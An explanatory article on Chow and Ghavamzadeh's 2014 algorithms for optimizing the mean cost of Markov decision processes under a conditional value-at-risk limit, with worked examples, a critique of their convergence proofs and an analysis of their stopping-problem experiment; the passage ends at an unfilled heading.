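# Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithms for CVaR optimization in Markov decision processes

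## What problem did Chow and Ghavamzadeh set out to solve?

*Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* is a 2014 paper by Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, using the costs or rewards that follow them. Most reinforcement learning methods aim for a low average cost. Chow and Ghavamzadeh also wanted to limit the worst outcomes. They defined that limit using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure of risk from finance, and gave algorithms that learn suitable decision rules from sampled experience.

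Chow was then at Stanford University's Institute of Computational and Mathematical Engineering and did part of the work as an intern at Adobe Research. Ghavamzadeh was at Adobe Research on leave from INRIA Lille, a centre of the French national institute for computer science. They posted the work on the preprint server arXiv in June 2014 and presented it that December at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference paper is eight pages long, and the proofs are in the longer preprint, which also lists Lucas Janson and Marco Pavone as authors.

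### Decisions and losses over time

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of decisions made step by step. At each step, the process is in some state x, and the decision-maker picks an action a and incurs a cost C(x, a). The process then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on x and a. For a shop, the state could be the stock on the shelves, the action could be the size of the next order, and the cost could be storage charges plus missed sales. Chow and Ghavamzadeh assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that costs may be random but stay within fixed bounds.

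A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The paper's notation for it is μ(a | x; θ), where θ is a list of adjustable numbers, so learning a good policy means finding good values for θ. One run of the process from its starting state produces a stream of costs, and the loss D of that run is their discounted sum:

D = C(x₀, a₀) + γ C(x₁, a₁) + γ² C(x₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Because actions, costs and moves all involve chance, the loss D is random, and two runs under the same policy can end with very different losses. The usual aim is to choose θ to minimize the mean of D. By that standard, a policy with a loss of 5 in every run is as good as one with a loss of 0 in 95 runs out of 100 and a loss of 100 in the other five.

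### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

To tell such policies apart, one can look at the upper tail of the loss. Fix a confidence level α close to 1; 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 are common choices in finance. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest loss level that D does not exceed with probability at least α. The conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst 1−α of outcomes. (Many later papers use α for the tail fraction itself, so that their 0.05 is the 0.95 used here.)

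Suppose a policy's loss is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02, and take α = 0.95. The mean loss is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. The VaR is 10, because the loss is at most 10 with probability 0.98, which is above 0.95, but at most 0 with probability only 0.90. The CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, which consist of the 2% in which the loss is 100 and another 3% in which it is 10. That average is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46.

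This calculation began by finding the VaR and then cutting off the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to skip that step. They proved that

CVaR(D) = min over ν of { ν + E[(D − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) },

where E stands for the mean and (D − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. In the example, ν = 0 gives 0 + 2.8 / 0.05 = 56. Raising ν to 10 leaves only the loss of 100 above the threshold, with an excess of 90, and the expression falls to 10 + (0.02 × 90) / 0.05 = 46. At ν = 20 it is back up to 52. The minimum is 46, the CVaR, and it lies at ν = 10, the VaR.

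Raising ν increases the first term at rate 1 and reduces the second at rate P(D > ν) / (1 − α). The expression therefore falls as ν increases while the share of outcomes above ν is more than 1 − α, and rises once that share is less than 1 − α. For fixed losses, the expression is convex in ν, so its graph has a single valley and a search that keeps going downhill in ν cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

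For discrete losses like those in the example, the common textbook definition of CVaR as E[D | D ≥ VaR], the mean of all losses at or above the VaR, can give the wrong value. Here it gives (0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100) / 0.10 = 28, which is too low because it includes all of the 8% of outcomes at 10 and so averages over the worst 10% instead of the worst 5%. Requiring D > VaR gives 100, which is too high. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that the correct calculation splits the probability at the VaR and counts only the part that belongs to the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper covered continuous losses, where no single value has positive probability, and their 2002 sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete ones. Chow and Ghavamzadeh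 define CVaR as the conditional mean only when the loss has zero probability of exactly equaling the VaR. Their algorithms use the minimization formula, which is correct in both cases.

### Why CVaR, and what the limit does

The older way to control risk, which Harry Markowitz introduced for investment portfolios, is to penalize the variance of the outcome. This penalizes a loss far below the average as heavily as one equally far above it. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that when losses are normally distributed, minimizing variance, VaR or CVaR picks the same portfolio, provided that α is at least 0.5 and the required average return is a binding constraint. Chow and Ghavamzadeh begin their argument for CVaR by observing that most losses are not normally distributed.

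Their main complaint about VaR is that it does not measure the losses beyond it. If the loss of 100 in the example grew to 1,000, the VaR would still be 10, while the CVaR would rise from 46 to 406. VaR is also not coherent. According to the summary of the definition in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014), a coherent risk measure is monotone (a loss that is never larger than another is never rated riskier), translation-equivariant (adding a fixed amount to every loss raises the risk by that amount), positively homogeneous (doubling every loss doubles the risk) and convex. Convexity and homogeneity together imply that the risk of two losses combined is at most the sum of their separate risks.

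VaR breaks that last rule. For example, two independent losses that are each 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0 both have a VaR of 0 at α = 0.95. But the chance that at least one of them occurs is 7.8%, so the VaR of their sum is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each loss and about 103 for the sum, well under the combined 160. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation violates a different rule, monotonicity. A loss that is 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0 has mean 9 and standard deviation 3, so its mean plus one standard deviation is 12. A certain loss of 10 scores only 10, even though it is never the smaller of the two.

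Sarykalin and colleagues point out that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR, and that CVaR can do worse than VaR on new data when the model of the tail is poor. These problems directly affect a learning algorithm, since at α = 0.95 only about one run in twenty provides information about the tail.

The problem that Chow and Ghavamzadeh pose is then:

minimize E[D] over θ, subject to CVaR(D) ≤ β.

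The user sets the loss tolerance β. If β is 20, the CVaR of the policy from the example (mean 2.8, CVaR 46) exceeds this limit, while a policy that always costs 5 (mean 5, CVaR 5) satisfies it despite having a higher mean. If β were below the CVaR of every available policy, the problem would have no solution, and the paper assumes that this does not happen. By the minimization formula, the constraint holds exactly when some ν makes ν + E[(D − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) at most β. The search can therefore cover θ and ν together, with no need to calculate each policy's VaR separately.

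### Why past costs matter

To minimize the mean cost, a decision-maker needs to know only the current state, because past costs don't affect the best choice. With CVaR, the current state is no longer enough, as a two-step example shows. The example has no discounting and uses α = 0.5, so the tail is the worst half of outcomes. The first step involves no decision and costs 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the decision-maker can either accept a certain cost of 5 or take a gamble that costs 40 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise.

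| Rule for the second step | Mean loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Always gamble | 14 | 26 |
| Pay 5 after a first cost of 0, gamble after 20 | 14.5 | 24 |
| Gamble after a first cost of 0, pay 5 after 20 | 14.5 | 26.5 |

The gamble is the better choice after a first cost of 20. The run is already in the worst half, so every further unit of cost counts in full, and the gamble has the lower average cost (4 against 5). After a first cost of 0, the certain payment is better because it keeps the run out of the worst half, where the gamble might put it. Choosing between the two actions at random, regardless of the first cost, gives a CVaR between 25 and 26. A policy that depends only on the current state therefore cannot meet a tolerance of β = 24, but one that also takes account of the cost so far can.

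In the same example, suppose the first cost was 20 and the decision-maker now recalculates the CVaR for the remaining step alone. The gamble has a CVaR of 8 and the certain payment has a CVaR of 5, so the decision-maker now prefers the payment, contrary to the plan that was best at the outset. Researchers call this time-inconsistency. It prevents the use of dynamic programming, the standard method for MDPs, in its plain form, because that method works backwards from the last step and requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal itself.

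In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott showed that when minimizing CVaR, which they call Average-Value-at-Risk, there is an optimal policy that needs only the current state and one further number, the threshold beyond which costs still matter. This threshold starts at ν and is updated after each step by subtracting the cost just incurred and dividing by the discount factor. Chow and Ghavamzadeh restate the result in terms of the time step, the current state and the discounted cost accumulated so far, and their actor-critic algorithms include the threshold in the state. More recently, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) similarly proved that for static risk measures, which evaluate the total cost of a run, there is a deterministic optimal policy that depends on the history only through the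 accumulated cost.

Both theorems concern minimizing a risk measure alone. When the aim is a low mean under a CVaR limit, randomizing can help. In the earlier example, the risky policy has a mean of 2.8, the safe policy has a mean of 5, and the CVaR limit is 20. Using the risky policy with probability 0.3 and the safe one otherwise gives a mean of 4.34, which is lower than the safe policy's, and a CVaR of 18.8, which is within the limit. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's policies are probability distributions over actions, so they allow such mixtures.

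The extra number can take a great many values. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022), which studies CVaR in problems where the task is to reach a target at low cost, gives an example in which the optimal policy needs an exponential amount of memory. The method must also find ν. Bäuerle and Ott note that each trial value of ν requires solving a whole MDP, and that the function to be minimized over ν is in general not convex once the policy is re-optimized for each value.

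They worked through a small example in which a gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, each with a 0.8 chance of winning the stake. At a confidence level of 0.123, the best policy is to bet everything every time, which leaves the gambler with either 0 or 160. At 0.975, the best policy is never to bet. Between these levels, the range of final capital narrows as the level rises. Even with one whole number as the state and only five decisions, the possible values of ν ran up to 400.

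### Research before the paper

Chow and Ghavamzadeh wanted a method that would scale to larger problems, and little was available in 2014. Kang Boda and Jerzy Filar had applied dynamic programming to CVaR in 2006, but Chow and Ghavamzadeh judged that this approach works only for small problems. Vivek Borkar and Rahul Jain had sketched a learning algorithm for an MDP with a fixed number of steps and a CVaR constraint. Prashanth observes that Borkar and Jain relied on a strong separability assumption about the costs.

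Before working on CVaR, Ghavamzadeh studied variance-related measures of risk, and in 2013 he and Prashanth L.A. published actor-critic algorithms for them. Actor-critic methods build on policy gradients, which use sampled runs to estimate how the objective changes with the policy's parameters, θ, and then adjust θ to improve it. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a second learner that estimates future cost, so that θ can be updated after every step instead of after every run.

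Several policy gradient methods for CVaR appeared within months of each other in 2014. In April, Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor posted a paper now titled *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014). Chow and Ghavamzadeh criticized its VaR estimate and convergence proof. In May, Prashanth, who was in the INRIA team from which Ghavamzadeh was on leave, posted two algorithms that minimize the mean of one cost while keeping the CVaR of a second cost under a limit. This problem is very close to Chow and Ghavamzadeh's, but their conference paper does not cite his work. Prashanth's algorithms update the policy only after complete runs, as does the first of the algorithms Chow and Ghavamzadeh published a month later. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's actor-critic algorithms update θ during a run.

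## How do the algorithms keep the worst losses within a limit?

Chow and Ghavamzadeh replace the limit on CVaR with a price. A policy may exceed the limit during learning, but each unit of excess adds a charge to its mean loss, and the algorithm keeps raising the charge for as long as the excess lasts. This is Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique for problems with constraints. It combines the mean loss and the limit in one function:

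L(θ, ν, λ) = E[D] + λ ( ν + E[(D − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − β ).

The expression in the outer brackets is the CVaR formula from the previous section minus the loss tolerance β. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the penalty per unit of excess over β.

When β = 20 and ν is at its best value, L is 2.8 + 26λ for the risky policy from the earlier comparison, which has a mean of 2.8 and a CVaR of 46. For the safe policy, which always costs 5, L is 5 − 15λ. The risky policy has the lower L at λ = 0, but the safe one does once λ passes about 0.054.

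The algorithms look for a saddle point of L, where no change in θ and ν lowers L and no change in λ raises it. At such a point the policy's CVaR is at most β, since otherwise a higher λ would raise L. If the CVaR is below β, λ must be 0, because lowering a positive λ would raise L. In practice the algorithms look for a local saddle point, where the condition on θ and ν need only hold for small changes.

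### The three gradients

The gradient of L with respect to a variable shows how fast L rises as that variable increases. The algorithms step against the gradient in θ and ν, which lowers L, and along it in λ, which raises L. The three gradients are:

- in θ: ∇E[D] + λ/(1 − α) × ∇E[(D − ν)⁺]
- in ν: λ ( 1 − P(D ≥ ν) / (1 − α) )
- in λ: ν + E[(D − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − β

The updates move ν towards the value-at-risk. They raise ν when the share of losses at or above it exceeds 1 − α, and lower it when the share is smaller. When some losses equal ν, L has a corner there, and the formula gives one of the possible slopes (a sub-gradient).

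The gradient in λ is the amount by which the CVaR expression exceeds β. The true CVaR is the minimum of that expression over all ν, so an error in ν can only make the excess look too large. If the averages are exact, such an error can therefore only make the algorithm too cautious.

The gradient in θ takes more work, because θ affects the loss only by changing how likely different runs are. Policy gradient methods use a general identity here: the gradient of an average over runs equals the average of each run's value times the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. A run's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the process's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. What remains is the sum of ∇ log μ(a | x; θ) over the steps of the run, which statisticians call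 the score. In the longer version of the paper, Chow and Ghavamzadeh arrive at

∇L = E[ score × ( D + λ (D − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) ) ].

The score points in the direction that makes the run's actions more likely. The algorithm steps in the opposite direction, in proportion to the weight in brackets, which makes costly runs rarer. Each unit of loss adds 1 to the weight below ν and 1 + λ/(1 − α) above it. The calculation uses only the policy and the observed states, actions and costs, so it needs no model of the process.

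### Algorithm 1: learning from complete runs

The policy gradient algorithm, Algorithm 1 in the paper, learns from complete runs and assumes that every run eventually ends. Each round has four steps:

1. Carry out N runs with the current policy and record the loss and score of each.
2. Estimate the three gradients by averaging over these runs.
3. Move ν and θ one step down their gradients, and λ one step up.
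4. If a value has left its permitted range, move it back to the nearest point inside.

All the step sizes shrink over time, those for ν most slowly and those for λ fastest. Eventually θ changes slowly enough for ν to adjust to it, and λ changes slowly enough for both ν and θ to adjust to its current value.

The algorithms keep ν between −Cmax/(1 − γ) and Cmax/(1 − γ), where Cmax is the largest possible cost of a single step. No run can have a loss outside this range. The algorithms also keep the policy parameters θ within a bounded set and λ between 0 and a cap. If λ settles at the cap, it may be too small to enforce the limit, so the pseudo-code in the longer version of the paper doubles the cap and continues.

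Suppose one round has ten runs with losses of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 12, and let α = 0.8, ν = 3.5, λ = 2 and β = 8. Four of the ten losses reach ν, a share of 0.4, which is twice the target of 0.2. The gradient in ν is 2 × (1 − 0.4/0.2) = −2, so ν rises. The four losses exceed ν by 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 8.5, which averages 1.2 over all ten runs. The gradient in λ is 3.5 + 1.2/0.2 − 8 = 1.5, so λ also rises. With step sizes of 0.1 for ν and 0.01 for λ, the new values are 3.7 and 2.015.

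The CVaR of these ten losses is 9, the mean of the worst two, so the policy exceeds the limit by 1. The other 0.5 in the gradient comes from ν still being too low.

For the update of θ, the runs have these weights:

| Loss | Number of runs | Excess over ν | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 31 |
| 12 | 1 | 8.5 | 97 |

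The run with a loss of 12 carries 61% of the total weight, so its score dominates the change in θ. The update makes all of that run's actions less likely, including any that didn't contribute to the high loss.

The number of such runs in a batch also varies by chance. If each run has a 10% chance of a loss of 12, about 35% of batches of ten contain no such run and 26% contain two or more. Replacing the 12 in the example with another 4 changes the gradient in λ from 1.5 to −2.5, so λ falls even though the policy is as risky as before. The estimates are correct on average, but they become noisier as α approaches 1 and the factor λ/(1 − α) grows. This factor is 10 in the example and would be 40 at α = 0.95.

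Larger batches reduce the noise. In the longer version of their paper, Chow and Ghavamzadeh used 100 runs per update in their experiment. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), the extended paper that appeared in a journal in 2017, used 500,000 runs per update in a similar experiment.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor's algorithm in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* finds the threshold by sorting the losses in each batch. For the ten losses above, it would set the threshold to 6 at once. The resulting gradient estimate is biased, though its bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Chow and Ghavamzadeh instead carry ν over from one batch to the next. In their reply to the conference reviewers, they reported that their method achieved a better CVaR on their test problem than a version of Tamar's algorithm adapted to their objective,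 but they gave no figures.

Both methods subtract the threshold from the losses in the tail. Tamar and his colleagues showed that without this step, applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs can produce an arbitrarily large error.

### Keeping track of the remaining allowance

Algorithm 1 updates only after a run ends, because the excess over ν depends on the loss of the whole run. Actor-critic methods update after every step, so they need a critic that predicts future costs, including any penalty for a bad outcome, from the current state. The original state x doesn't contain enough information for this prediction, because runs with very different past costs can reach the same state, as in the earlier two-step example.

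Chow and Ghavamzadeh therefore define an augmented MDP, in which the state is the pair (x, s). The number s is Bäuerle and Ott's threshold, the part of ν that remains after the costs so far. A step with cost C changes it from s to (s − C)/γ. Dividing by γ adjusts the remaining allowance for discounting, because a unit of cost at the next step counts only γ times as much as one now. Ordinary costs stay the same, but the end of the run brings an extra charge of

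λ (−s)⁺ / (1 − α),

which is zero unless the costs have used up more than the whole allowance.

For example, suppose that ν = 10, γ = 0.5, and a run has costs of 4, 8 and 12. Then s goes from 10 to 12, then to 8, then to −8. With λ = 2 and α = 0.8, the final charge is 2 × 8 / 0.2 = 80, and discounting over three steps reduces it to 10. Calculating the charge from the total discounted loss gives the same result. The loss is D = 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, which is 1 above ν, so the charge is 2 × 1 / 0.2 = 10.

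This works for any run. After T steps, s equals (ν − D)/γᵀ, and discounting multiplies the final charge by γᵀ, so the two factors cancel. The total discounted cost in the augmented MDP is D + λ(D − ν)⁺/(1 − α), the same quantity that serves as the weight of a run in Algorithm 1. Its mean is the value function V(x₀, ν), the expected cost from the starting state with the full allowance. The Lagrangian becomes

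L = V(x₀, ν) + λ(ν − β).

The risk term is now part of an ordinary value function. Every cost in the augmented MDP depends only on the current state and action, so V(x, s) equals the average of the current cost plus γ times V at the next state. A critic can learn V from this relation one step at a time.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls adding such a number to the state "stock augmentation". It lists Chow and Ghavamzadeh's paper among the alternatives, although their actor-critic algorithms do add the number.

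### The actor-critic algorithms

The critic approximates V(x, s) by a weighted sum of features, which are fixed functions of x and s, and learns the weights. After each step, it compares its old estimate with a new one based on the cost just observed:

δ = cost + γ V(x′, s′) − V(x, s).

A positive δ, or temporal-difference error, means that the step turned out worse than the critic predicted. The algorithm then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the error and makes the policy less likely to choose that action. Judging each action by what immediately follows it, instead of by the loss of the entire run, reduces the noise but lets errors in the critic's estimates affect the policy. The penalty for excess losses still arrives only at the end of a run. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) criticize this delay in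 Bäuerle and Ott's formulation.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh present two main versions, which differ mainly in how they update ν. The fully incremental version updates everything at every step. It can't wait to see whether the run's loss exceeds ν, so it uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that estimates a slope from the values of a function at two nearby points. The critic supplies both values, and the estimated gradient is

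λ + [ V(x₀, ν + Δ) − V(x₀, ν − Δ) ] / (2Δ),

where Δ is a small number. No extra runs are necessary. Suppose that the policy ignores s and that the critic has learned the average costs in the ten-run example exactly. With Δ = 0.25, its values are 14.8 at ν = 3.75 and 16.8 at ν = 3.25. The estimate is 2 + (14.8 − 16.8)/0.5 = −2, which matches the earlier result. In practice, it depends on how well the critic has learned the effect of changing ν.

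The other version, which the paper calls semi-trajectory-based, updates θ at every step but ν only at the end of a run. It lowers ν by λ times the step size if the run's loss was below ν, and otherwise raises it by λ(1/(1 − α) − 1) times the step size. With λ = 2 and α = 0.8, the multipliers are 2 and 8, so the decreases and increases balance when one run in five has a loss of at least ν. This version does not need the critic to estimate the gradient in ν, but it gets only one piece of information about ν per run.

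According to the paper's text, this version also updates λ only at the end of each run. The pseudo-code in the longer version of the paper does the same, but the conference paper's pseudo-code updates λ at every step.

For policies that depend on s, the two estimates of the gradient in ν can differ even with a perfect critic, because starting with a larger allowance ν also changes which actions the policy chooses. SPSA includes this effect, while the update at the end of a run only counts whether the loss reached ν. Chow and Ghavamzadeh present both as estimates of the same gradient.

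The fully incremental version has a weakness in how it updates λ. Its estimate of the gradient in λ is ν − β at every step except the last, which adds the excess loss. If ν is below β, λ therefore falls until the final step, however large the losses have been.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh also describe a variant with two critics. One estimates the ordinary expected loss, and the other estimates the expected excess over ν, divided by 1 − α. The second estimate is available at every step, so λ can be updated without waiting for the final penalty. The critics also no longer have to predict costs that include λ, so their targets do not shift whenever λ changes. However, the second critic adds approximation errors of its own. In the later journal paper, Chow and colleagues called this approach less desirable in many practical applications for that reason and because it slows convergence.

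### Do the policies take past costs into account?

A conference reviewer asked whether the method considered only policies based on the current state and might therefore miss better policies that use the history. Chow and Ghavamzadeh replied that their actor-critic policies use the augmented state, which includes s, and so can react to past costs. For Algorithm 1, they had used policies that depend only on x, "for simplicity and notational convenience".

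Because of this simplification, Algorithm 1 could not learn the best rule in the two-step example, since that rule depends on the first cost. The same derivation of the θ-gradient would work for a policy that also depends on s, with μ(a | x, s; θ) in place of μ(a | x; θ). But the policy gradient algorithm in the longer version's experiment uses policies that depend only on x, and according to Muni and colleagues, most policy gradient methods for CVaR are still restricted to such policies.

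## What do the convergence proofs and the experiment show?

Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove one convergence theorem for the policy gradient algorithm and another for the actor-critic algorithms. In the first, they show that θ, ν and λ converge with probability 1 to a local saddle point of L, provided that the limit of λ is below its cap.

The theorem requires the action probabilities to change smoothly with θ. For each variable, the step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the search can move as far as necessary, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of sampling noise vanishes. The step size for λ must also become negligible relative to the step size for θ, which must itself become negligible relative to the step size for ν.

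The 2014 proof also assumes that the process can get from any state to any other. Taken literally, this contradicts the assumption that every run ends, because a finished run cannot return to earlier states. In the 2017 journal version, Chow and colleagues instead assume a fixed upper bound on the length of a run. They also require at least one policy to have a CVaR strictly below β, while the 2014 version allowed a CVaR of exactly β.

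### How the proof works

Because the step sizes differ, the proof can treat the variables one at a time, starting with ν while θ and λ stay fixed. Many small steps average out the sampling noise, so ν follows a differential equation that descends the gradient of L. (Where L has a corner, the equation allows any of the possible slopes, which makes it a "differential inclusion".) L falls along this path until ν reaches the value-at-risk of the current policy, where L is smallest.

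The proof then treats ν as settled and considers θ, which moves downhill on L until the gradient in θ is zero or θ reaches the edge of its permitted range. Finally, it treats both as settled and considers λ. By the envelope theorem from mathematical economics, the changes in θ and ν caused by a small change in λ have no first-order effect on L, because both are already at a minimum. λ therefore moves uphill on L until the excess over β is zero or λ reaches 0 or its cap.

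If λ settles at a cap too low to enforce the limit, Chow and Ghavamzadeh call the result a spurious fixed point. In the previous section's comparison with β = 20, λ must reach about 0.054 before the algorithm drops the risky policy, so a cap of 0.05 would be slightly too low.

Doubling the cap does not always fix this. If the current policy's CVaR is above β and every small change to the policy would raise it further, no value of λ will bring it down to β. The doubling then never ends, even if another policy meets the limit.

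### Is the result a locally optimal policy?

Chow and Ghavamzadeh claim in their abstract that the algorithms converge to "locally risk-sensitive optimal policies". A conference reviewer asked whether reaching a saddle point of L implies a local optimum of the original problem, and they did not answer this in their reply. It does. To see why, let G be the CVaR expression minus β, so that L = E[D] + λG, and let an asterisk mark values at the saddle point.

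1. As the previous section explained, a saddle point has G* ≤ 0 and λ*G* = 0, so L* = E[D*].
2. For any nearby θ and ν with G ≤ 0, E[D*] = L* ≤ E[D] + λ*G ≤ E[D]. No nearby choice that respects the limit has a lower mean.

However, a policy can be optimal without being a saddle point. Suppose that the decision-maker chooses once, at the start, between the risky and the safe policy, with probability θ of choosing the risky one, and that β = 28.

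| Choice | Mean | CVaR | L, with ν at its best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky (θ = 1) | 2.8 | 46 | 2.8 + 18λ |
| Even odds (θ = 0.5) | 3.9 | 28 | 3.9 |
| Always safe (θ = 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 − 23λ |

Even odds are the best choice within the limit, since a higher θ breaks the limit and a lower θ raises the mean. But "always risky" has a lower L than even odds when λ is below 0.061, and "always safe" does when λ is above 0.048, so at least one of them has a lower L for every λ. L is linear between even odds and either extreme, so a small shift in θ toward the one with the lower L also lowers L. Even odds are therefore not a local saddle point for any λ.

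No other choice is a saddle point either. A choice with a CVaR above 28 breaks the limit. A choice with a CVaR below 28 would need λ = 0, and then taking slightly more risk would lower L.

This small problem satisfies all the assumptions of the journal version's theorem but has no local saddle point for the algorithm to reach. With time-scales as far apart as the proof requires, the algorithm would cycle. While the policy is risky, λ rises. Once λ passes 0.061, the policy shifts to the safe option and λ starts to fall. Once λ drops below 0.048, the policy shifts back. The convergence theorem therefore needs a further condition.

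### The gaps in the proof

One gap is that Chow and Ghavamzadeh don't prove that the settled ν changes gradually with θ, or that the settled θ and ν change gradually with λ. The argument requires both, but they write only that both "can be easily seen". In the example, the value-at-risk jumps from 5 to 10 as θ passes 0.5, and the settled θ jumps from one extreme to the other as λ changes.

In explaining their method, Chow and colleagues require ν to change gradually with θ. It does so if the losses have a continuous distribution with enough probability around the value-at-risk. But they assume finitely many states and actions, fixed costs for each state and action, and a bounded run length. A run can therefore have only finitely many different losses, so the value-at-risk can change only in jumps.

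The other gap is in Step 3 of the 2014 proof, which is meant to show that the limit of θ and ν is a local minimum of L for fixed λ. The step assumes the opposite, so that some nearby point has a lower L, and restarts the downhill path from that point. L cannot rise along the path, so returning to the original limit would be a contradiction, but the proof does not show that the path returns. The same reasoning would wrongly show that every local maximum is a local minimum. A downhill path that starts exactly at a maximum stays there, but one that starts slightly lower moves away and does not return.

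The journal version has a sound argument for ν alone, because L is convex in ν. Its outline then infers that the overall limit is a local saddle point because L acts as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along the path. But L need not be convex in θ, so for θ this shows only that the path ends where the gradient vanishes or at the edge of the permitted range. The counterexample above shows that the stated assumptions are not enough to close this gap.

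Part of the theorem still holds. If all three variables converge and λ ends below its cap, the final policy satisfies the CVaR constraint, because otherwise λ would still be rising.

A conference reviewer called the algorithms "heuristics with no meaningful guarantees". Chow and Ghavamzadeh replied that reaching only a local optimum might be unsatisfying, but it did not make an algorithm with a convergence proof a heuristic, since the same complaint would apply to every gradient-based method. The reviewer accepted this. The reply is a reasonable defence of local optimization in general, but it relies on a proof that does not fully establish even local optimality.

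### What the actor-critic theorem adds

The actor-critic theorem states the same kind of convergence, and its proof has the same gaps because it uses the same argument for θ and λ. The theorem also requires two further demanding conditions.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh show that the critic's weights converge, but only to the solution that its fixed features allow. If those features cannot represent the true value function, some error remains however long the algorithm runs. The fully incremental version requires this error to vanish faster than Δ, the small shift in ν used to estimate the slope. At Δ = 0.01, errors of 0.01 in each of the two critic values can change the estimated slope by as much as 1.

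The samples must also come from the discounted visiting distribution, which gives the state at step k a weight proportional to γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, a state at step 14 counts about half as much as one at the start. Following the policy, as the pseudo-code does, gives every step the same weight, so the theorem does not cover the algorithms as people would normally run them. One could draw the right samples by ending each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and keeping only the last state, but this discards most of the data. Chow and Ghavamzadeh acknowledge this limitation and list a proof for ordinary sampling as future work, as Chow and colleagues do again in 2017.

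Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence, so a user cannot work out from them how many runs are enough, or how far a policy may be from the limit on CVaR when training stops. In 2014, Chow and Ghavamzadeh knew of no convergence rates for algorithms with several time-scales, even those that ignore risk.

### The stopping experiment

Chow and Ghavamzadeh tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem. A buyer sees a price and either accepts it or pays a small cost to wait, after which the price rises or falls by a fixed factor. At the last step, the buyer must accept the current price. With rewards in place of costs, this is the problem of pricing an American option, a standard test for risk-averse methods.

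Chow and Ghavamzadeh reported large reductions in CVaR in the conference paper. In the longer version from July 2014, they reported much smaller reductions for the same problem, with results on a different scale.

| Algorithm | Mean, conference | CVaR, conference | Mean, July 2014 | CVaR, July 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no risk limit | 16.08 | 69.18 | 0.88 | 2.09 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 19.75 | 25.75 | 1.11 | 1.76 |
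| Actor-critic, no risk limit | 16.96 | 122.61 | 1.20 | 2.65 |
| Fully incremental actor-critic, CVaR limit | 22.86 | 31.36 | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| Semi-trajectory actor-critic, CVaR limit | 23.01 | 34.81 | 1.22 | 2.39 |

In the conference results, the policy gradient algorithm cut CVaR by 63% and raised the mean by 23%. The actor-critic algorithms cut CVaR by 72% to 74% and raised the mean by about 35%. In the July results, the reductions in CVaR were 16% and 10%, and the fully incremental actor-critic policy exceeded the loss tolerance in 3.1% of test runs, compared with 2.9% for the actor-critic policy with no risk limit.

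Both sets of results point in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence. Chow and Ghavamzadeh give no error bars and do not mention repeating the training. They compare their algorithms only with versions that ignore risk, not with another risk-averse method. In the conference results, the simple policy gradient algorithm beat both risk-limited actor-critic algorithms on mean and CVaR, even though only the actor-critic policies can use past costs.

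A more serious problem is that the July settings give the algorithms no conflict between mean cost and CVaR to resolve. The price starts at 1, rises by 50% with probability 0.65 and otherwise falls by 20%. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, the discount factor is 0.95, and the buyer has at most 20 steps. Waiting one step multiplies the price by 1.255 on average, or 1.19 after discounting, and adds the waiting cost. The best policy is therefore to buy at once for a certain cost of 1, which minimizes both the mean and the CVaR.

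Four of the five learned policies have a higher mean than this. The fifth, from the policy gradient algorithm with no risk limit, has a reported mean of 0.88, which no policy can achieve with the settings in the appendix. The difference is about seven standard errors for the 1,000 test runs, so chance does not explain it. The results evidently came from different settings.

They do not fit the conference results either. The CVaR of a loss is at most √(α/(1 − α)) standard deviations above its mean, which is 3 at the appendix's confidence level of 0.9. The conference paper gives a standard deviation of 32.09 for the actor-critic algorithm with no risk limit, which puts the CVaR 3.3 standard deviations above the mean.

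### Had the algorithms converged?

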